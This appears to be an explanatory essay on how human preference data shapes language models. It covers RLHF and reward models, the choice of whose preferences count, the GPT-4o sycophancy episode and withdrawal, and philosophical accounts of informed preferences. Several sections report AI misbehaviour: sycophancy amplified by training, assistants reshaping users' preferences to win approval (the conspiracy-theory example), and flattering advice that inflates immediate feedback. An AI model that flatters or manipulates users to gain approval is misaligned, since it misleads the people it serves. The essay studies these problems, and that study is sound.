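# Whose values a language model should reflect: choosing which human preferences to optimise

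## How people's choices become a model's behaviour

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. At that stage it only continues documents. Developers train it further to make it an assistant that answers questions, and an important part of this training uses people's choices. In preference training, someone reads two or more answers to the same request and picks the best one, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind people picked. Engineering alone cannot settle which answers the model should learn to give, because people disagree about what makes an answer good. A single person may also choose an answer because it is comforting, confident or agreeable, and think worse of it after learning that it was wrong. Developers therefore have to decide which people's preferences count, which of a person's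 preferences count, and when accuracy should override both.

Suppose a user is about to quit a job to start a business and asks an assistant what it thinks of the plan. Answer A praises the plan with confidence. Answer B points out a mistake in the costs and states how uncertain the assessment is. Answer A is more pleasant to read, and a user who has already decided may well prefer it, but answer B could prevent a serious loss if its correction is right. The same model can give either answer to the same request because it assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws from them. Training changes how likely each kind of answer is.

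### From a choice to a score

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained the model to imitate those answers. The model then generated several answers to each request, and raters, the people whose judgements are used in training, ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking yields a set of pairs (36 for nine answers), and each pair records which answer the rater preferred. Researchers call these records preference data.

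InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to some 33,000 requests, but an assistant must also answer requests that nobody has rated. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how raters would choose. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives it in a few lines. Give each answer a positive strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of the two strengths, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network puts out numbers that can also be negative, so write each strength as exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves

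P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and the chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

If 100 raters compare the two answers on the business plan and 70 choose A, setting the chance of choosing A to 0.7 and solving for the difference gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split would give 0, and 90 votes for A would give about 2.2. To train the reward model, the algorithm computes a loss for each recorded choice, which is the negative logarithm of the chance the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose, and adjusts the reward model to make the loss smaller. Over these 100 votes, the total loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85. A wider gap would lower the loss on the 70 votes for A by less than it raised the loss on the 30 votes for B.

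That number does not record why the 70 chose A. They may have liked its tone, missed the mistake in the costs, or checked the costs and concluded that B's objection was wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) adds that a comparison does not show how strongly a rater felt, or whether the rater was expressing a personal taste or a view of the public good. Seventy people who slightly prefer A and thirty who are alarmed by it produce the same 0.85 as a hundred people who would each pick A seven times out of ten.

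In practice, a hundred raters almost never see the same pair. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons went to just one contractor each because of cost, so the data on a single request usually held one vote and couldn't show disagreement. A gap like 0.85 then has to come from many similar requests on which raters chose differently. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the raters correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the remaining fifth's choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the raters in the training data. The scores therefore captured something that raters shared, at least within a group recruited and instructed by the same company.

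The theory behind a single score is weaker than its everyday use suggests. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem showing that one number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, argues that essentially none of the conditions hold for raters, because their preferences drift during the work, depend on how the interface frames the comparison, and cover several qualities at once, such as tone, length and honesty. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, add that the Bradley-Terry model came from matching players in games, and that it is unclear why it should suit answers, most of which are compared with very few others. They do prove that reward models of this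 type converge as the amount of data grows, which gives the practice some foundation, but the proof concerns how well a model fits raters' choices and not whether those choices were good.

### From a score to the assistant's answers

In the last step the language model writes answers to further requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person reads the answers at this point; for InstructGPT the step used about 31,000 requests without any human labels. Since the reward model is only an imitation of raters, a language model trained hard against it can drift towards text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. In simplified form, training maximises the average of

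r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / earlier probability of the answer)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. A small β means strong optimisation pressure, that is, a strong push towards high-scoring answers and away from the model's earlier behaviour.

At the exact optimum of the simplified formula, the odds of A against B equal the earlier model's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the earlier model gave the two answers equally often. With β at 1, the multiplier is 7/3, so the trained model would give A 70 times for every 30 times it gave B, matching the 70 raters who chose A and the 30 who chose B. InstructGPT's developers set β at 0.02, which raises the exponent to about 42, so B would practically never appear. Real training stops short of that optimum, and InstructGPT's developers also mixed some ordinary text prediction back in, so the calculation shows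 only the direction of the effect. Still, it explains how a majority among raters can turn into nearly uniform behaviour in a model. If raters lean towards sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise when correction is needed, training can amplify that leaning in the same way.

Training on human choices does not generally make answers less true. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Raters can often recognise a fabrication when they have the source in front of them. An error in the user's business plan is harder to find, because a rater has to work through the costs.

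### Where someone decides whose preferences count

Few developers have described their raters in as much detail as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a 2022 system that has long been superseded. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It selected them with a screening test, partly on how closely their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and about three quarters were under 35. The requests and answers were almost entirely in English.

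The contractors wrote some of the requests used to train the reward model, but about four in five came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to guess what those customers wanted. In the business-plan case, a contractor has nothing at stake and knows nothing about the user's savings, while the user knows the circumstances but badly wants to hear a yes. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers, since separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy.

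Raters can only choose the best of the answers they are shown, and all of those answers may be wrong. If every sampled answer praises a flawed business plan, raters cannot vote for a correction. The interface also limits which preferences raters can record. An early data-collection screen at the AI company Anthropic offered eight grades of preference and no tie, so a rater who found two answers equally good had to favour one. Training then reduced the grades to a win or loss. InstructGPT's interface encouraged ties when answers were of similar quality, but the developers dropped those ties from the reward model's training.

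Raters also follow instructions. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it reversed that priority, telling them in most cases to rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. The exception was when another answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside "high stakes" fields such as medical or legal advice. The rater has to decide whether resigning from a job belongs among those fields, and A's chances could depend on that decision. Instructions can also have too strong an effect. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes hedged on simple questions that had one fairly clear answer, and they suspected this was partly because raters had been told to reward intellectual humility.

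Somebody then has to combine the raters' choices. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices already applies a rule for doing this, although nobody may have chosen that rule deliberately, and voting theory offers others. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average preference is always the right target, and suggested that developers might give more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

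Finally, companies write principles for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and these shape the instructions to raters and other parts of training. Outsiders can't easily check how closely training follows the principles. Lambert calls the path from written specification to data to behaviour largely unaudited, because the companies keep their preference data closed.

The InstructGPT paper has a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", which lists the researchers and OpenAI's customers as influences alongside the raters. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The customers supplied most of the requests, and a customer may want something that its own users do not, such as a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible. Customers got access through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees,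 which tilted the customer base towards the company's own networks. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the technique can align a model to a particular group for a particular application. They said they were not claiming that their contractors, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone at once.

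### What now supplements or replaces human choices

In 2025 and 2026, a human rater's choice is one of several signals used in training, which also include feedback from another AI model. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed, a model compares answers using a short list of written principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that the public generally has no part in writing such lists, and that the lists compress other perspectives into a line of text. One principle, for example, asks for the response that a non-Western audience would be least likely to find harmful or offensive. The method shifts the decision from raters to the people who write the principles. Under a principle that favours candour about risk, the model would pick B, while under one that favours encouragement it could pick A, and no rater need see either answer. According to Lambert, the balance between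 human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and many newer teams leave out human data because it is slow and expensive to collect.

Developers can train a model without human preferences when a program can check its answers. A program can confirm that a mathematical solution is correct, that code passes its tests, or that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter the user asked for. A model cannot increase these rewards through flattery, but they cover only part of the business-plan case. A program could verify the sum in the cost table, but not whether this person should resign.

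Users also provide a signal when they give an assistant's answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users, and that their relative weights shape the result. In April 2025, an update to its GPT‑4o model added a reward based on thumbs data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and it began to withdraw the update within days. A rater compares answers, but a user who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one, so the approval is no evidence that the user would have chosen praise over a correction.

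### Which people, and which of a person's preferences

Adding signals does not settle what they should measure. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things an AI system might align with. The definitions below are his, and the third column applies them to the user with the business plan.

| Target | The assistant does | With the business plan |
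|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user tells it to do | Gives an opinion of the plan; A and B both comply |
| Expressed intentions | what the user means it to do | Tests the plan, if the user wanted it tested |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Praises the plan, if the user tends to reward praise |
| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | Points out the mistake, if the user would want to know of it |
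| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for the user | Weighs security, health and independence, whatever the user hopes to hear |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Also considers people who depend on the user's income |

Gabriel moves down the list because each target has a problem that the next one eases. Literal obedience gives people what they said rather than what they meant, as with King Midas. Intentions can rest on false information, such as the user's figure for the costs. Behaviour seems firmer evidence, but the same behaviour can fit many different aims. A user who rewards answer A may want encouragement, believe the praise, or like short answers. Behaviour also reveals little about rare situations, such as resigning to start a business. Gabriel's deeper objection is that revealed preferences have no clear authority. People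 choose things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and people who have long gone without may have learned to want less.

Asking what the user would want with full information removes errors of fact, but someone must then estimate a preference that nobody has expressed, and a well-informed person can still want something harmful. Harmful wants are less of a problem if the model serves the person's interests, but people are not entitled to everything that is in their interest, and one person's interests may conflict with another's. Values can take rights and fairness into account, but reasonable people disagree about values, which again raises the question of who chooses them. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. He denies that collecting more of people's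 choices could identify such principles, because what people choose does not by itself establish what a system ought to do.

Preference training is harder to place on this list than it seems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes current practice as relying heavily on what people's choices suggest they want, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also describes it as an attempt to infer values from revealed preferences. Ouyang and colleagues, however, described their target as the user's intention, which contractors inferred from the request. Thumbs data fit the description of revealed preferences much better than that of intention, so a developer who gives them more weight changes the training target as well as the source of the data. The learning method also matters. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that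 inferring a reward from observed behaviour corresponds to revealed preferences, whereas methods that try to correct for people's cognitive biases come closer to informed preferences.

Whose preferences should count is easily confused with which of a person's preferences should count. The first question is whether the contractor, the user, the user's family or the wider public should have a say. The second arises once that is settled. A person's momentary preference is what they choose on the spot, before checking the answer or living with its results, while their considered preference is what they would choose with better information and time to reflect. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people also have preferences about their own preferences. The user may enjoy praise, for example, and wish to be someone who asks for criticism. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the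 company's first account of the withdrawn update, described the failure in similar terms, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

Better recruitment changes only whose preferences a developer collects. A developer could replace 40 contractors with a representative sample of the world's population, show each person answers A and B for thirty seconds, and still collect only momentary preferences. The developer could instead keep the same hundred raters, give them an afternoon with the cost table, and ask again. Votes for A might fall from 70 to 20, which would move the score gap from 0.85 in A's favour to about 1.4 in B's. The vote might also barely change, if the raters thought the mistake was small or believed that someone about to take a risk needs encouragement more than correct arithmetic.

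## The view that a model should serve what its users choose

Some people hold that a model should serve its users' preferences, as shown by their choices. Developers who follow this view train an assistant to give people the answers they pick, return to and pay for. Critics see this as pandering. Defenders reply that optimising for anything else replaces the user's idea of a good life with somebody else's.

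### Why the user's own choice should decide

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for letting people choose for themselves in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can, and has more at stake. Outsiders who interfere in a purely personal matter have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. In the business-plan example, only the user knows how much they hate the job and whether a failed attempt would feel worse than never having tried. Mill also argued that judgement, like a muscle, grows only with use, so people who let others choose for them miss a chance to develop it, even when the others choose better.

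Mill meant this for adults, and for choices that mainly affect the chooser. He also allowed others to advise, argue and plead, even when this is unwelcome, as long as the person makes the final decision. Mill wrote that an officer may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide. Mill's argument therefore counts against an assistant that tries to stop the user from resigning, but hardly against one that mentions the mistake in the costs.

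Economists reached a similar position by another route. Consumer sovereignty, a term that the economist William Hutt popularised in the 1930s, is the principle that consumers' purchases should determine what firms produce. Welfare economics, which studies whether a change makes people better off, usually applies this principle by counting a person as better off with A than with B if they would choose A when both are available. A developer who adopts the principle doesn't have to rank candour above encouragement, just as an economist doesn't have to rank opera above football. But the principle assumes, among other things, that buyers know what they are getting. Economists use the term credence goods for services whose quality a buyer can't judge even afterwards, such as some medical treatments and car repairs. Much of an assistant's advice is similarly hard to judge, since a user whose business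 fails may never find out whether the costs or bad luck caused the failure.

There is also a practical argument for this view. A developer can record which answer a user picked and whether they renewed their subscription, but can only estimate the user's true interests. Users cannot prove that estimate wrong, since the estimator can treat any protest as more evidence that they don't know what is good for them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves can ignore everything those people actually say. Choices are ambiguous evidence, as Gabriel pointed out, but users can at least correct that record by choosing differently.

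The danger also grows with the number of users. A friend who decides what you can bear to hear is one adviser among several, but a company that trained ChatGPT to steer people towards their supposed interests would be applying one judgement to all its users, mostly without their knowledge. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The company would also have a financial stake in that judgement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made an argument of this kind in October 2025, when critics attacked a plan to allow erotic content for adults. He wrote that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world", though Fortune (2025) reported that he still ruled out content that harms other people.

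### How developers follow users' choices

The simplest method is to train on feedback from live users, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind GPT‑4o's sycophantic update of April 2025. The person who asked the question then judges the answer, instead of a contractor.

Public leaderboards use votes to compare whole models. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, a visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site converts the votes into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model that estimates one strength for each language model instead of one for each answer. Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, the voters get no instructions on what to value. In 2024 the site's operators moved slightly away from taking users' choices at face value by offering rankings that adjust for length and formatting,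 because both were attracting votes.

Neither method gives different people different answers. OpenAI conceded in its first account of the April update that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries said, in their own words, about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other value. Some wanted guardrails and others objected to them. People also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers cannot record. The replies averaged 40 words and show what came to mind first, but a model built to fit the average preference would clearly not be what many of these people asked for.

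The obvious way to serve what users choose is to personalise the model. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) defined a personalised model as one that learns from an individual user's feedback, and distinguished three things it might adapt to: the user's values or ideology, their taste in style, and facts about them. They argued that models were already personalised, but to the wrong people. Five contractors had supplied half of the judgements in the data for one OpenAI system, which Kirk and colleagues called the "tyranny of the crowdworker". When asked what a wedding looks like, that system described a Western one. If users could adapt the model to themselves, they would have more control over it and would not have to accept the developer's values where their own differed. Kirk and colleagues also listed risks that researchers have since tried to measure,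 including dependence and a model that confirms whatever its user already believes.

They proposed three tiers of limits, each of which overrides the tiers below it. The first consists of restrictions that follow from law, such as those on terrorist content or threats of violence, which the model's developer must build in. The second consists of rules that the developer, or a company that builds a product on the model, chooses to add, such as a requirement to present several viewpoints on a contentious subject. In the third, users set their own preferences within these limits, so they could have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist one.

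No law forbids an assistant to praise a bad business plan. A bank that offered the assistant to its customers might require it to point out errors in their figures, and the user could then decide only how gently it did so. Without such a rule, the user could switch the criticism off. The public therefore sets only some of the limits, since it acts only through the law, and companies write the rules that fall between the law and the user's choices. Kirk and colleagues assumed that these companies would act in good faith or that governments would regulate them. They also noted that anyone with enough skill and computing power can build on an openly released model and ignore the limits.

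### The withdrawal of GPT‑4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o and other older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that there was no transition period. In a question session on Reddit, one user complained that GPT‑5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Another user, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, credited GPT‑4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Altman promised on 8 August to bring the model back for paying subscribers and to watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. He later called the sudden removal a mistake. By 12 August all paying users had the model again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

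On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) gave users fifteen days' notice that it would remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. It removed the model on 13 February, but let business and education customers use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reported that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition against the decision. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT‑4o had made them feel it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, found people training their own copies through OpenAI's service for software developers, where the model was still available. A clinical psychologist, Stephanie Johnson, told him that some of these users were losing a support system and might grieve as they would for a friend. She also thought that socially isolated people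 could benefit from practising conversation with a friendly chatbot.

In public, OpenAI justified retiring GPT‑4o almost entirely by pointing to what users chose. The company said that the people who had asked for the model wanted time to move their work and liked its warmth, and that it had since given newer models a friendly style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT‑4o each day. The same announcement repeated the principle of "treating adults like adults". People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that To Vima republished, that OpenAI officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to push its users towards safer alternatives. The company was also facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT‑4o.

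In August 2025, Altman had already written that treating adults like adults would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want", in a post quoted by TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*. He worried about people who feel better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudges them away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it", as Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* reported. That wording lets users define their own well-being, but OpenAI still has to judge whether a particular user is moving away from it.

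The 0.1 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Its denominator includes people on free accounts, who could not select GPT‑4o. Subscribers paid at least $20 a month and had to find the model in a submenu for every new chat. Estimates of the number of people the figure represented ranged from about 100,000 to several hundred thousand.

If OpenAI withdrew GPT‑4o because of cost, it acted consistently with consumer sovereignty, which does not oblige a firm to keep making something that few people buy. If the reason was safety, the company overrode its users. Many of them had used the model for months, compared it with its successors and still wanted it back, so their attachment is hard to dismiss as a momentary preference. Persistence alone doesn't show that the choice was good for them, since people also keep returning to things they depend on. Whether GPT‑4o harmed its users is a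 separate question that has to be settled by evidence.

### Preferences that adapt to what is on offer

The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of welfare if people stop wanting what they cannot get. His title refers to Aesop's fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen took up the problem in his work on poverty. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widows reported poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who did not protest about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see it as a wrong. Before the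 programme, a planner who counted only their complaints would have had no reason to improve the water supply.

Someone who has only used flattering assistants may likewise never ask for a critical one, and a lonely person may prefer a chatbot's company because no one else is available. The figures for GPT‑4o have the same weakness. Some people who moved to GPT‑5.2 may have come to prefer it, and others may just have stopped looking through the submenu, but OpenAI counts both as a shift in demand.

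Defenders of choice have two replies. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argued that adjusting one's wants to one's options is often perfectly rational, and that a person's own appraisal of a preference can separate the good cases from the bad. This partly gives up the view it defends, because if people's appraisal of their preferences decides which ones count, the target is no longer simply what they choose. The other reply is that anyone who discounts adapted preferences will mostly overrule the people with the fewest options. Taking away a lonely person's chatbot does not give them a friend, so it would be better to offer more options, for instance by showing users both A and B, or by letting them try a more critical setting for a week. This second reply is a good one because offering more options improves the evidence about what users prefer and leaves the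 decision with them.

### Assistants that change the preferences they serve

A trained assistant may also change people's preferences in ways that earn it approval. Micah Carroll and four colleagues formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every step with one fixed reward function. Their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state θ (their preferences, beliefs and emotions) and gives each possible θ its own reward function. The assistant's actions can alter θ as well as the outside world. The same action can then score well by the person's current preferences and badly by those they had last year, so the designer has to choose which preferences to use for scoring.

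In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially scores this at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a believer, who scores more of it at +100. If the designer adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total after three rounds is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that aims only for Bob's approval does best by converting him. Scoring everything by his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob is already a believer when he starts using the system, it would then work to keep him one.

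Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules. They likened standard RLHF to a rule that uses only the person's final preferences, since raters judge an answer after reading it and the model gains by persuading them, through flattery if necessary. Making the system plan only one step ahead does not remove the problem, because clickbait is rewarded immediately. The most cautious rule allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all, and in the Bob example it permits no action. These are toy cases, and they prove only that each rule can fail and that the formal structure cannot distinguish manipulation from education. A teacher who takes a bored pupil through dull early lessons until the pupil loves music would produce the same pattern of scores as a manipulative system.

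Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) later applied the idea to whole populations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulating people whose personal assistants keep a running estimate of their values. At each step the estimate M moves part of the way towards the user's current values V, and the assistant pulls the user back towards the estimate by α × (M − V), where α is the strength of its influence. Suppose a user's caution about money, on a scale from 0 to 1, jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 after a first business fails, while the assistant's estimate is still 0.2. With α at 0.1, the assistant pulls the user's caution down by 0.06 in the next step. When the influence was strong and the estimate changed slowly, people in the simulations got stuck with values that no longer suited their circumstances. The model also allows for "trust traps", in which people keep using an assistant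 because it agrees with them, even though the values they share do not suit the world around them. Tomašev and colleagues assumed the pull and did not measure it, but they cited experiments in which AI systems shifted people's opinions. In one, short conversations with a model weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, so influence can also run in the opposite direction to Bob's.

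Defenders can answer that every adviser influences people, and that an assistant trained to serve users' true interests would do so too. Carroll and colleagues found this when they tested a rule that treats one set of preferences as correct. Someone has to choose that set, and the system may still push the person away from it. They also observed that people help one another acceptably without solving the problem. The answer is fair as a comparison with rival views, but the practical argument for following users' choices was that they provide evidence the developer has not made up. Training on approval weakens that argument to the extent that the assistant has already shaped those choices.

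### What the assistant would answer

Taken strictly, this view implies that an assistant shown the business plan should give A to people who prefer praise and B to people who prefer criticism, and learn which they prefer from their earlier choices. The advantage over a single reward model, which could give everyone the majority's answer, is that people who want B can have it. The user in the example has already decided and badly wants a yes, so they would get A.

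A defender who follows Mill more closely could avoid that result. The user wants a business that makes money and chose this plan because of a wrong figure, so correcting the figure serves the user's own aim, just as the officer's warning serves the man at the bridge. The assistant would mention in a friendly tone that one of the costs looks wrong, then let the user decide whether to resign and how much more criticism to hear. This version is more attractive, but it follows the user's aims rather than the answer they would click on. If the user has set the assistant to give only encouragement, a developer who optimises for users' choices has no reason to override that setting.

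## The view that a model should serve what people would want on reflection

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that a model should serve its users' considered preferences, even when users ask for something else in the moment. They agree with the defenders of choice that the standard should come from the user, but they see no reason to train a model on preferences that come from a mistake, a passing mood, or a habit the user would rather not have.

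### Informed preferences in philosophy

The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential statement of this position in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He accepted a principle he called preference autonomy, that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for them. He also thought that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. To hold both views, he distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In the business-plan example, the wish to resign is a manifest preference, and it is also a true one if the person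 would still want to resign after learning the corrected costs.

In working out what a utilitarian society should maximise, Harsanyi also excluded some true preferences, namely those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. A malicious person may be calm and well informed, so the exclusion comes from a moral principle and not from that person's own preferences. A developer who follows Harsanyi therefore needs a rule about harm to others as well as an estimate of what the user would want on reflection.

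The philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for finding out which desires deserve respect. In a 1979 passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he called it "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning the whole process of confronting desires with relevant information. On his account, a desire is irrational if it cannot survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts. The judgements must be repeated because people can know a fact without its affecting what they want. The user would have to go through the corrected costs several times and picture the month in which the savings run out. If the user still wanted to resign after that, Brandt would call the desire rational, however risky the plan.

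Full information creates a difficulty, because a person who knew everything would want different things. The pseudonymous crazy88, co-author of a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the times is good for that person, but a fully informed version of them would already know the times and not want to look them up. The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), avoided the problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. Let A be the actual person, and A+ the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his reasoning about means. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were about to take A's place.

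Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear fluids, although Lonnie finds them distasteful. For Railton, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts. A doctor who recognises dehydration would therefore recommend the same drink without having to consult Lonnie-Plus.

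However, information does not settle every conflict between desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term second-order desires for what Hirschman described as preferences about preferences. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug and wishes not to be moved by the craving. The addict could learn every fact about the drug and still have both desires. Frankfurt thought that the desire a person endorses is more truly that person's own. The user who enjoys praise but wishes to want criticism has a milder version of this conflict. Learning that the costs are wrong would not end it, so a developer would also have to know which desire the user endorses.

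### Extrapolating the wishes of humanity

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to humanity as a whole. He wanted to specify the goals of a future AI system far more capable than people, and feared that any list of values written by programmers would leave something out. He proposed that the system work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. The system would act on these wishes where they converge. The extrapolation would run once, and its result would determine the system's goals.

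A comment under crazy88's post explains the basic operation with the example of someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water. An AI system that only predicts behaviour would predict that the person will drink it. A system whose model of the person separates beliefs from wants could replace the false belief with its own knowledge, rerun the model of the decision and find that the person wants water. The commenter concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that it is hard to extract coherent wishes from one. Replacing the belief also assumes that the system knows better. That is easy to accept with bleach, but the assistant's objection to the costs in the business plan may be wrong.

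CEV also leaves open whose wishes to extrapolate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that someone would have to decide whether to include embryos and people with severe dementia, and that a process based only on humans might treat animals and digital minds ungenerously. CEV also might not settle whether one person should resign, since humanity's wishes may never converge on it. For everyday advice, the relevant version is what crazy88's post calls Personal CEV, which extrapolates a single person's wishes and so raises the same questions as Railton's adviser.

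### Feedback after the consequences

Developers cannot interview an ideally informed user, but they can ask real users to judge advice again after it has had its effects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary preference training goes wrong because raters who judge an answer immediately must predict its consequences, and the answer itself influences that prediction.

Suppose the user values success in the new business at 10, failure at −10 and staying in the job at 0. Answer A convinces the user that the chance of success is 80 per cent, so the user values the advice at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the real chance is 30 per cent, users who resign on such advice end up with 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 on average. Answer B persuades the user to stay, so it is worth 0. A scores 6 points higher than B on immediate feedback, but 4 points lower on average when the people giving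 feedback know the outcome. A model trained on immediate feedback can therefore improve its score by giving users false hope.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad advice to collect data would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The assistant talks to a customer, the customer makes a decision, and a separate language model simulates what happens next. An evaluator compares two such interactions only after this simulation. The simulation may contain errors, but it does not depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by making the future sound better.

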